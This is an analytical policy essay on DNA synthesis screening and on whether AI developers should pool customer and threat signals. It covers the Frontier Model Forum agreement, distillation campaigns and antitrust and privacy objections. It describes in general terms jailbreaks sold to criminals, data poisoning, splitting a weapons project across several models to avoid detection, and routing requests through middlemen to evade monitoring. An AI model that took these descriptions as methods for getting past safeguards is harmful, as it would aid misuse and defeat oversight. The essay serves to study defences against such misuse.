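Follow-up questions also take staff time and annoy customers, and a company that skips them can sell more cheaply. Automation may reduce the staff time, though it won't persuade a company that sees no reason to check customers at all. Carter and colleagues cite work in which AI models with access to publication and sanctions databases checked customers as accurately as human experts, at about a tenth of the cost.

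DNA manufacturers have asked the government to solve this problem. In June 2026 a group of scientists, security experts and former officials published an appeal for compulsory screening and record keeping, as reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories include leaders of US DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the appeal's organisers. The manufacturers have a commercial interest here, because a law would make their rivals pay for screening, as they already do. Still, their request suggests that voluntary agreement is not enough, since they have the longest experience of it. However, they want a duty to screen, which is different from a safe harbour, since companies don't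 need protection from lawsuits to check their own orders.

### Government rules on screening

US rules have moved slowly from advice towards obligation. The health department's 2010 guidance was voluntary, and so was the 2023 update, which also covered "the detection of orders meant to circumvent screening", according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened, but companies certified their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

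The replacement is the policy of 5 November 2026, which arrived 15 months late and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the main change as verification. To supply federally funded researchers, a company must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
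- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test screening services and suppliers by trying to get past their checks, which addresses the IGSC's lack of retesting. The health department will publish a list of compliant suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers who buy elsewhere can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years.

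The policy also changes who reports. Verified screening services will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. This lets the government see reports from across companies but, like FinCEN, it will see only what somebody has flagged.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to pay for screening. In warning about divided orders, Kevin Esvelt was partly objecting to the minimum length of 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the DNA-making machines that laboratories already own. According to 王, she points out that the new rules apply only to new machines, and that the government encourages manufacturers to take back old ones but doesn't require it. NIST's work also depends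 on funding that Congress may not provide.

Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening to the private market. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

British policy still relies on guidance. The UK Government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* recommends much the same customer checks as the IGSC protocol and extends them to some of the special chemicals that DNA-making machines use. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, and Seltzer and colleagues count it, with the UK guidance, among the screening rules that US exporters have to follow abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to influence screening abroad too, because foreign companies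 that want to sell in the US will have a financial reason to screen. If that happens, screening could become common worldwide without a treaty, though each company would still be screening only its own orders.

### Proposals to compare orders across companies

Official guidance has dealt mainly with orders split within one company. The 2024 US framework called on suppliers to look for pieces of a dangerous sequence that the same customer ordered in bulk or over time, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. This resembles the rule that a bank must add up a customer's deposits across its own branches. Seltzer and colleagues argue that guidance built around single providers and single orders leaves the industry vulnerable to anyone who spreads orders across several providers.

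SecureDNA probably comes closest to filling this gap. Many suppliers could send their orders through its software, which uses cryptography to keep the sequences private. Baum and colleagues propose that it also monitor which pieces of a controlled sequence customers have ordered from different suppliers. If the pieces began to add up to the full sequence, the system would alert the suppliers or the police. Suppliers could then pause orders in progress and demand proof of authorisation before making any of the remaining pieces.

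The software already screens orders, but comparing orders across suppliers would work only if enough of them used it. Baum and colleagues think this is more realistic than asking governments to pool their records, since countries are unlikely to share such data. They hope that a free service from a non-profit in a neutral country will be easier to accept. The product is their own, and they say only that it "could potentially" spread widely enough.

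Seltzer and colleagues propose something closer to section 314(b). Their network would collect sequences and customer information from DNA companies, analyse them in real time and send out alerts, while protecting participants from liability. They model it on aviation, where airlines and other companies contribute safety data to a shared system so that analysts can find hazards that no single company would notice. The pooled records would also allow an estimate of how often people split orders or shop around after a refusal, for which nobody has good figures, and would show which common sequences some companies flag and others don't.

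America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in 2025, recommended that officials and industry work together on a way for DNA synthesis companies to share data and screen for malicious customers. The Senate bill would make such sharing compulsory through its mechanism for detecting split orders.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle to all of these plans. A company's DNA orders can reveal which drug or crop it is developing long before it files a patent, and suppliers compete partly on discretion. Elegen's *Biosecurity* page, which describes the manufacturer's IGSC screening, opens by promising that customers' sequences are "Secure and Confidential". Seltzer and colleagues would limit the network to the minimum data it needs, with strict agreements on use. They warn that a careless design could expose members to new liability, antitrust trouble or a competitive disadvantage.

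A voluntary network would have to offer companies something in return to overcome these fears. It would also need high participation, because a customer could buy a missing piece from any supplier outside it. Under a mandatory scheme, companies would join to avoid penalties or the loss of federally funded customers. Seltzer and colleagues don't choose between the two. After 17 years, the IGSC's voluntary protocol has given companies a common way to screen but no routine way to compare orders, so pressure to compare them will probably have to come from outside the consortium.

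## What AI developers share with each other now

AI developers have gone further than the IGSC's members. Six have signed an agreement to exchange information about attacks on their models and about the models' dangerous capabilities. But most of what they have publicly described sharing is techniques, which can't be used to link the parts of a project split across providers.

### The agreement of March 2025

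Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to its *Publications* list. The FMF is small, with revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. Its board has one person from each of the six firms, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). A firm that wants to join must be able to develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute.

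All six firms signed the agreement in March 2025. Over the previous year, the FMF had worked with the firms' experts and lawyers to determine what they could share and what legal protection they needed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. That protection presumably comes from the contract, because Congress has not given AI developers a safe harbour like section 314(b).

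The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards or corrupt it. Jailbreaks are the obvious example, and another is "data poisoning", which means planting harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share who is behind an attempt, how they went about it, or what technical traces they left.
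- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to build a biological weapon. This category is about models rather than customers.

The firms limited the agreement to serious risks to national security and public safety, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ordinary fraud, the subject US banks most wanted to discuss, seems to fall outside it.

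The definition of a threat also fits split projects badly, because it describes people who attack a model. Someone who divides a weapons project into ordinary questions and puts them to three developers doesn't break into anything or trick any model, and each model gives an answer its developer would have approved. The FMF's examples of threats come from hacking, where the attacker usually does something visibly wrong. Members could perhaps still read the definition broadly enough to cover such a customer, since they may use shared information to improve systems that detect "potential misuse".

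Members share information through a private channel that the FMF maintains. The FMF says it built the legal and technical systems behind the channel to keep exchanges confidential, protect the firms' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its announcement and later updates don't explain how the channel works, such as whether a warning goes to all other members or only some, or how fast it arrives.

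The rules on using the information are clearer. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed nine permitted uses, including testing models, strengthening safeguards, planning for incidents and improving threat detection, all strictly for safety and security. US banks may use what they learn from each other to decide whether to keep a customer's account. Nothing on the Forum's list plainly allows developers to do the same, although one entry mentions "threat actor profiling". A developer that received a warning about a named customer could apparently use it to improve its monitoring, but might need to get legal advice before closing the account.

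### What members say they have shared

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) first reported results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had successfully shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and mentioned security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols. In May it added that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It gave no figures and described no particular case. The FMF has published nothing comparable even to FinCEN's count of SARs that mention section 314(b), which is a weak measure of success, so outsiders have to rely on the FMF's own account.

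Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told a congressional hearing in June that criminals advertise jailbreaks for as little as $99 a month, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). Buyers can try the same jailbreak on every developer's model, so a developer that finds one for sale can plausibly help its competitors by sharing it. The Frontier Model Forum has since drafted a common scale for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is, and is taking comments on it until 21 December 2026. The rating combines how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and use, according to the forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

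Members have also used the agreement to write joint material on dual-use prompts, meaning requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A question about how a virus survives in the air might come from a hospital engineer or from someone planning an attack. The material covers cyber and biological risks, and includes datasets for testing models and documents on good practice for models' answers. In February the FMF said it hoped to share more about this work later in the year, but its list of publications in September had no title on the subject.

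This is probably the joint work most relevant to split projects, because their pieces are mostly dual-use prompts. If all six developers handled borderline questions with the same care, a customer would gain less by taking each question to the most lenient of them. But common guidance, like the IGSC's protocol, doesn't give a developer information about what the same customer asked elsewhere.

The February update also announced a pilot to share information with companies outside the FMF, starting with other developers of advanced models. The FMF was still working on the pilot in May, and the September list included no update on it. The FMF's members do not include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any start-up, according to an August 2026 Just Security article, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

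The table places what the FMF has described on the four levels of sharing.

| Information | Level of sharing | What the FMF has said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and other ways past safeguards | Techniques | Members have shared them, including whole collections |
| Attack vectors | Techniques | The agreement covers them |
| Cyber-threat indicators | Technical indicators | The agreement covers them |
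| Potential threat actors | Customer identities if a member names the person; otherwise techniques | The agreement covers them |
| Test datasets on dual-use prompts | Techniques if developers wrote the prompts; records of activity if customers did | Members have produced them together |
| Dangerous capabilities of models | None, since they don't concern customers | The agreement covers them |
| A customer's prompts and the model's answers | Records of activity | Not on the list |

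The FMF's announcement, annual report, progress update and issue brief don't describe members exchanging customers' names or records of what customers asked. Somebody would need those signals to find a project split between companies, unless the customer had left the same technical trace at two of them. Members may share more than the FMF reveals. The channel is confidential, and developers have an obvious reason not to advertise that they discuss their customers with competitors.

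The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has no obvious place in its scheme for a developer to investigate a customer jointly with a competitor. Its May brief separates sharing and reporting from a third activity, incident response, which means containing an ongoing incident and repairing the damage. The affected developer leads the response, with help from outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and sometimes government agencies, but the FMF doesn't list other developers among the helpers. It describes the purpose of sharing as "collective learning and prevention", which suits a jailbreak better than an urgent question about one customer. The FMF also told a government workshop in May that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

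US banks already discuss live cases with each other. AI developers could add something similar to their agreement, but the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) hasn't described anything like it.

### The distillation case

Developers had a more selfish reason to share information once other companies began copying their models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Adversarial distillation uses large volumes of outputs from another developer's model, obtained in violation of that developer's terms.

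A company might send another developer's model thousands of difficult science problems, ask it to explain its reasoning each time, and train its own model on the problems, reasoning and answers. It might also ask the original model, the "teacher", to mark the work of its own model, the "student", and explain the marks. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several such methods and notes that people also use all of them for harmless purposes, which makes detection hard. The student can pick up the teacher's skills without its safeguards, so the Forum treats copying as a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

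Distillation resembles a split project because each request looks ordinary and only the pattern across requests is suspicious. In most ways it should be an easier case for pooled detection. The developers are themselves the victims, so they have a financial reason to cooperate, and a campaign is usually so large that each developer can see part of it alone, whereas a weapons project might involve a few dozen questions. But the companies doing the copying are competitors, and joint action against a competitor is more likely to raise antitrust concerns than joint action against a terrorist.

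Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each described distillation of their models within two weeks of one another in February 2026. The FMF published its brief on distillation the same month but did not propose a joint defence in it. On 6 April, Bloomberg reported that the three developers had begun working together against Chinese companies that copied their models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites unnamed people, described as familiar with the matter, who said the developers were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation attempts.

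Two days after Bloomberg's report, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) that the firms had "announced plans" to share information and would publicly report what they found. Bloomberg had cited anonymous sources, not an announcement. Later in April, the US government accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and promised to help companies coordinate against them.

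Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, gave a more cautious account in sworn testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June. Representative Vince Fong asked how the United States could avoid depending on Chinese models. Meserole replied that foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trailed by perhaps four to six, and that he thought distillation was part of the reason. He said the information needed to counter distillation was scattered across many companies. But the FMF had been obliged to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and its members had not discussed how to counter it, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026).

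Meserole made this admission only in his spoken answer. In his written statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and adds in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The committee's summary of the hearing quotes his remark about the shrinking lead but leaves out the part about antitrust.

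Bloomberg's report and Meserole's testimony are compatible on detection. Bloomberg reported that the firms were sharing information to detect distillation, and Meserole didn't deny it. He said members had approached identifying distillation cautiously and hadn't discussed countering it, a contrast that would be odd if they had said nothing to each other about identifying it. By the spring of 2026, members had most likely exchanged some information on how to recognise distillation, with lawyers watching closely. They may have shared only descriptions of suspicious patterns, like those in the FMF's own brief. Neither Bloomberg's opening account nor Meserole's answer mentions members comparing particular accounts or prompts.

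Bloomberg's report and Meserole's testimony conflict on whether the firms were jointly doing anything to stop copying. Bloomberg wrote that they were working together "to try to clamp down", and described them in its headline as uniting "to combat" copying. Two months later Meserole said that FMF members had not even discussed countermeasures. His testimony deserves more weight, because he was speaking under oath about his own organisation and Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. He had some reason to emphasise the legal obstacle, since he was asking for antitrust guidance at the same hearing. He also spoke only for the FMF, so two members could have discussed countermeasures privately. That seems unlikely if their lawyers were nervous about such discussions even inside an organisation with antitrust safeguards.

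In August, Just Security supported the narrower reading. It said US companies were not collaborating to stop distillation and blamed fear of antitrust law. The article is only partly independent evidence, because it relies on Meserole's testimony and its authors contributed to a bill that would give developers antitrust protection. They also report that employees of leading developers often say privately that company lawyers are a central reason for the lack of cooperation.

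The same article cites a list from the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, of signals that developers could usefully share: account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and "hashed prompts". Hashing turns a prompt into a fixed string of characters, so two developers can discover that they received an identical prompt without showing it to each other. Comparing hashes could work well against distillation, because a company trying to copy several models may well send them all the same questions. It would do little against a split project, because each developer receives a different question and the hashes don't match.

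### One customer, several developers

The fullest public account of customers spreading their work across AI developers is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) through millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, DeepSeek and Moonshot had each drawn on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which come from four different developers.

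The agencies say the Chinese companies used several developers' models to get the best features of each, and to spread out their activity so that nobody watching at a single point would detect it. The first reason doesn't involve evading detection, and many ordinary programmers also use several developers' models because they think each is good at something different. An alert based on the number of developers a customer uses would therefore be nearly worthless without some other sign of misuse.

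The companies also avoided dealing with developers directly by buying access through cloud platforms and a grey market of middlemen known as "transfer stations", which get around the developers' ban on customers in certain countries. Some requests went through aggregators, services that offer many developers' models in one place, and these automatically obscured details about the user. If a developer blocked one route, software switched the requests to another.

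These methods weaken the case for sharing technical indicators alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI compared network addresses, they might find that the same aggregator had contacted both, but any of the aggregator's customers could produce that match. Or they might find no match, because the company had used a different middleman for each developer. DNA manufacturers face a similar difficulty with resellers. In line with this, the agencies urge developers to correlate activity with cloud platforms and aggregators as well as with each other, which would mean sharing well beyond the FMF's six members.

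The developers recognised at least part of the activity on their own. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale, and Axios names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the accused. Anyone who compared the accusations could see that the developers faced overlapping groups of companies. Bloomberg reported in April, after these accusations, that developers were sharing information, and in September the agencies described the activity across all four developers' models.

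What the developers shared in the spring didn't stop the copying. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to train its Kimi K3 model. This is weak evidence against pooled detection, since members had apparently shared little and had not discussed countermeasures, but it suggests that talking about how to recognise distillation isn't enough by itself.

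Developers also publish reports on hackers and other criminals who misuse their models. Meserole's written testimony cites 2025 reports by Google and Anthropic as evidence that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI throughout cyberattacks, from studying a target to breaking in and stealing data. Attackers could easily divide these stages between developers, using one company's model to help research the target and another's to write the code.

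FMF briefings are one documented route by which such findings reach other developers. Around the time of the 2025 agreement, the FMF arranged for researchers at other firms to be briefed on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports and several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. It said the briefings covered "key lessons" from its members' publications, so they apparently conveyed the lessons of a case but not which accounts to look for.

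Publishing has some advantages over a private channel. A public report reaches start-ups and SpaceXAI as well as FMF members, and competitors who read it aren't making a private arrangement. But the person who misused the model can read it too, which gives the developer a reason to leave out details that would help a competitor find the same customer. Publishing can also be slow. Joyce told the June hearing that Google publishes its report on AI threats every quarter. A customer who split a cyberattack between two developers could finish long before the next one appears.

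## The case against pooling signals among competitors

AI developers share little information about their customers with each other, and some critics oppose sharing more. Some of them worry that the largest developers could use safety talks to hold back competition. Others worry that customers could lose service everywhere because one provider suspected them. These concerns need separate answers, since a scheme could be fair to small competitors and still treat customers badly.

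### Market power

Most of the recent criticism responds to a proposal other than signal sharing. In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and for antitrust law to let competitors coordinate it. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, the regulations would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would make that worse. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The Trump administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

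In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

Critics understandably distrust an agreement to slow down, because outsiders cannot tell whether the developers want to make their models safer or keep prices up. Suppose three developers each plan to release a better model in the spring, and they agree to wait until the autumn. The delay might give their safety teams time to find a serious flaw. It also means that none of them loses customers to the others in the meantime, and all three can go on selling their older models without cutting prices.

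In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about agreements between AI developers to slow or coordinate releases. Most of the experts quoted in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though several wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily if the technology changes. A third wanted the government to regulate developers directly instead. The Chamber didn't name the experts, so readers can't tell whether any of them work for companies with a stake in the answer. It also didn't ask about sharing threat signals, so the answers don't show what the experts think of that.

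A warning about a jailbreak takes nothing away from customers, unlike a coordinated delay, which keeps a product from them. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, a prominent critic, accepts this distinction in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), writing that companies don't need to collude to share safety information. Her main concern is liability. Companies are careful partly because injured people can sue them, and investors avoid products likely to attract expensive lawsuits. She fears that large AI companies with permission to collude would form a cartel that no longer faced this pressure.

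Her argument does apply to one part of signal sharing. A safe harbour like the one in section 314(b) would stop a customer from winning damages over a mistaken warning. Developers would then share more but have less reason to check a suspicion before passing it on.

#### Objections to sharing itself

Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, criticises Project Glasswing, a security arrangement that is already running. Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Claude Mythos model so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software. The companies would also share sensitive information and best practices with each other. Singh thinks this could break antitrust law and describes two ways it could harm competition.

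First, the members can fix their products before anyone else. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser while competing browser makers wait, and attackers may find the competitors' products easier to break into once the model is public. CrowdStrike, a large security company and a member, has the same advantage over smaller security companies that are not members. Singh adds that nobody outside knows how Anthropic chose the members. Second, the members' best practices could become standards that other companies have to meet, including those that had no say in them.

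Both problems could arise with pooled signals. The Frontier Model Forum is a closed group without start-ups. If its members tell only each other about a jailbreak and then block it, criminals have a reason to try it on smaller developers' models. A large business choosing an AI supplier might then notice that the small developers have more incidents. Eventually business customers, insurers or regulators might expect every developer to belong to a sharing group, even those the group won't let in.

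Smaller and open-source developers already have a similar fear that government testing frameworks will entrench closed models with government approval. Only a handful of companies attended a briefing on the federal framework for testing advanced models, according to a source quoted by Fortune (2026). These developers object to who writes the testing rules, but not to warnings about misuse.

Sharing information about customers creates a further risk, because some customers are also competitors. A start-up might pay for access to three large developers' models while building its own. If one developer suspects it of adversarial distillation and warns the other two, the start-up could lose all three suppliers in a week. The developers would have a financial interest in that decision. Even without a ban, each developer could see from shared activity records how much a customer spends with its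 competitors and on what kind of work, and could use that information to win business. Neither problem arises when developers share only techniques.

#### The supporters' reply

Supporters answer that the law can protect sharing without protecting a cartel. The main proposal in Congress is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 alongside a House version. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal, according to a one-page summary from Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill covers distillation only by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, as Just Security explains, so large developers couldn't use that provision to act together against an American start-up. They could still make an honest mistake about who was behind an account,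 because many distillers buy access through middlemen.

Supporters also argue that legal doubt hurts small companies most. In-house lawyers at a large developer can spend weeks on a proposal to share information, but a start-up may drop it. The bill's protection would be open to developers of any size. Lawfare argued in March 2026 that the mere perception that enforcers might act can stop cautious companies from cooperating. If so, keeping the law unclear blocks harmless agreements as well as harmful ones.

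Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups and is openly suspicious of large technology companies, also supports sharing. Its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) describes sharing information about the misuse of models as a critical defence against cybercrime, and asks the agencies for a safe harbour that would cover it. The safe harbour would exclude companies with market power in highly concentrated industries, which could still share subject to the usual case-by-case antitrust review. The firm argues that these companies can afford the lawyers and have often collaborated despite the uncertainty. Its example is Microsoft adopting a Google standard for connecting AI agents, but it is much safer for competitors to agree on a technical standard than on the names of suspicious customers.

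This compromise would help start-ups warn each other, but it might leave out the companies whose signals matter most. Someone splitting a project between well-known models will mostly use those of a few large developers. If those developers count as having market power, their lawyers would be as wary of sharing signals as they are now. A safe harbour that covered large developers only when they also shared with small ones would answer the entrenchment objection more directly.

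The Schiff–Banks bill is easier to criticize because it covers coordinated delays as well as threat sharing. Just Security defends including delays on the grounds that a limited release of one advanced model achieves little if a competitor releases a similar one to everybody. Developers would have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. But delays are much more controversial than sharing signals, and somebody who supports only sharing has to accept both or oppose the bill. Two separate bills would show how much of the opposition is to delays.

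The market-power argument is convincing against sharing groups that exclude other developers and against letting developers punish customers who compete with them, but weak against sharing techniques with any developer that wants them. Three kinds of evidence would help settle what remains in dispute. The Forum could publish how many outside developers receive its warnings, and how long after its members they receive them. An auditor could check how many of the customers named in warnings were building competing products. Start-ups could report whether several developers had cut them off at about the same time. If outsiders got the warnings promptly and few of the named customers were competitors, the objection would be much weaker.

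### Surveillance and exclusion

Suppose the person who deposits $4,000 at each of three banks is an honest trader with three market stalls. She asks the teller about the reporting threshold only because reading about the rule made her curious. The first bank becomes suspicious and tells the other two, and all three close her accounts. She could clear the matter up in five minutes if she knew what it was, but none of the banks has to tell her that they shared information about her. When she applies to a fourth bank, it may have received the same information.

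Without sharing, the customer might have lost one account and kept the other two. The three closures also look like independent judgements, although they all stem from one conversation at a counter. A fourth bank that learned of them could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the suspicion was well founded.

In a 2018 report, GAO estimated that about 80% of banks in the south-western border region had closed accounts for reasons connected with money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. That figure doesn't show how many accounts each bank closed. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's figures show about 343,000 account closures in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier. Account closures are therefore common enough to matter, but neither figure shows how many of the customers were innocent or how many closures began with a tip from another bank.

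US banks also have a fairer way to share bad news about customers. A company called ChexSystems collects their reports of accounts closed over unpaid debts or suspected fraud, and other banks check its files before opening an account. Under federal credit-reporting law, a bank that turns someone down because of their file must tell them, and the person can get a copy and dispute mistakes. Section 314(b) gives customers no comparable right to see or correct what one bank has told another.

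#### Civil-liberties objections

Civil-liberties groups have also objected to sharing laws because information pooled by companies tends to reach the government. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation both opposed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act before Congress passed it in 2015. They argued that its definitions were too vague and its legal immunity too broad, and that personal information would flow through the Department of Homeland Security to agencies such as the NSA. The law requires a company to remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to a threat, so a company that doesn't know what is in its data has less to remove. The government may also use what it receives to investigate some crimes unrelated to hacking, such as threats of serious violence.

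The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect a customer's records at a bank, so investigators can often get them without a warrant. When banks share signals, each bank's files also hold information from the others, and an investigator can find more in them.

Conservatives have raised similar concerns. In January 2024 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, complained that after the 2021 attack on the Capitol, FinCEN had circulated material suggesting that banks search payments for terms such as "MAGA" and "Trump". Critics on both sides fear that once companies have a channel for reporting suspicious people, whoever holds power will influence who counts as suspicious.

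The stakes could be higher with AI than with banking. A bank statement may show that somebody paid a clinic, but that person may have told a chatbot about a diagnosis, an affair and a lawsuit. Researchers who study dangerous subjects are also likely to set off false alarms. A graduate student researching how viruses spread through the air will ask many of the same questions as a terrorist. If one developer bans her and warns the others, she could lose access to every leading model and fall behind colleagues who still have it. She could switch to a model that runs on her own computer, but a terrorist could do the same, and no developer would see what either of them asked.

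#### The supporters' reply

Supporters can point out that a provider acting alone also makes mistakes, often because it knows too little. Asking the second bank one question might have saved the trader's account. Banks and AI developers can already close accounts over a private suspicion, often with little explanation, so a ban on sharing wouldn't give customers a right of appeal.

This is a good answer to the claim that sharing always hurts innocent customers, but a weaker answer to the claim that sharing makes each mistake more harmful. Sharing might reduce the number of innocent people who lose an account while leaving those who do unable to open one elsewhere.

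A few rules would limit the damage. A developer that receives a warning could treat it as a reason to check its own records, and ban the customer only if it finds misuse there. This would protect the graduate student if her questions to the second developer were harmless. It would also protect someone who had deliberately split a project so that each developer's records looked innocent. To stop that person, a developer has to act partly on what others have seen, which is what worries the critics. In that case, a right of appeal to a reviewer who can see the combined records would be a better safeguard.

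Secrecy is also harder to justify for AI developers than for banks. Banks keep quiet about SARs so that suspects don't learn of an investigation and move their money. A customer whose AI account has stopped working already knows something is wrong, so telling her that another company's warning played a part gives less away. The disclosure could still help a criminal work out which account had attracted attention. Developers could reduce that risk by delaying the notice or leaving out details that would reveal how they detect misuse.

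FinCEN's published figures can't resolve the dispute because they don't cover customers who lost accounts. A better test would be to follow a sample of shared warnings and record how often the recipient closed the account, how often its own records supported the suspicion, and how many customers got their accounts back on appeal. Two groups of reviewers could also assess the same customer files, with only one group seeing another company's warning. The critics would be right that a warning alone can spread suspicion if seeing it made reviewers much more likely to ban customers already known to be innocent. Supporters would have the better case if the warning mainly helped reviewers recognise split projects and appeals quickly corrected the remaining errors.

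## Does pooling catch more than each provider working alone?

Pooling could plausibly expose split projects that single providers miss, as both its supporters and critics tend to assume, but how much it helps depends on what the providers share. If they only compare lists of suspects, they may find only people whom at least one of them already suspected.

### A calculation with two developers

Suppose two AI developers have the same million customers, 100 of whom are each splitting a harmful project between the two developers. Each developer's monitoring flags 30% of those 100 customers and 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

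One developer working alone flags 30 splitters and about 10,000 innocent customers, which is 1% of the nearly one million innocent customers it has. Only about one flag in 330 is correct. If each review takes half an hour, staff spend around 5,000 hours checking all the flags.

Now the developers compare lists and investigate only the customers whom both have flagged. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so a false flag at one developer doesn't make a false flag at the other more likely. The chance that both flag an innocent customer is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, which leaves about 100 innocent customers on both lists. The chance that both flag a splitter is 30% of 30%, which leaves nine splitters. One flag in 12 is now correct, and the reviews take about 55 hours.

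Requiring two flags raised the share of flagged customers who were guilty (precision) from 0.3% to about 8%, but it cut the share of guilty customers who were flagged (coverage) from 30% to 9%.

Comparing lists doesn't raise coverage by itself. If the developers investigated everyone whom either of them flagged, they would find 51 splitters, but they would find the same 51 if each worked through its own list without sharing anything.

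Pooling can catch more indirectly, because each developer can flag people more freely if it can check its list against another's. Suppose each one loosens its monitoring until it flags 60% of the splitters and 5% of the rest. About 36 splitters and 2,500 innocent customers then appear on both lists, which is more splitters and fewer innocent customers than one developer flagged alone before loosening its monitoring. However, each developer's own list now includes around 50,000 innocent people.

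All of these figures assume that the developers' errors are independent, and they won't be. A virologist asks about dangerous viruses whichever model she uses, so a second developer's flag probably adds no new information about her. Suppose 1,000 of the innocent customers are researchers like her, and each developer flags 90% of them and 1% of innocent customers overall. Both developers flag 810 of the researchers, and the number of innocent customers on both lists rises from 100 to about 890. Precision falls to one in 100. That is still better than one developer alone, but most of the people under investigation are now legitimate scientists.

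| Whom the developers investigate | Splitters | Innocent customers | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone on one developer's list | 30 | about 10,000 | 1 in 330 |
| Anyone on either list | 51 | about 19,900 | 1 in 390 |
| Only customers on both lists | 9 | about 100 | 1 in 12 |
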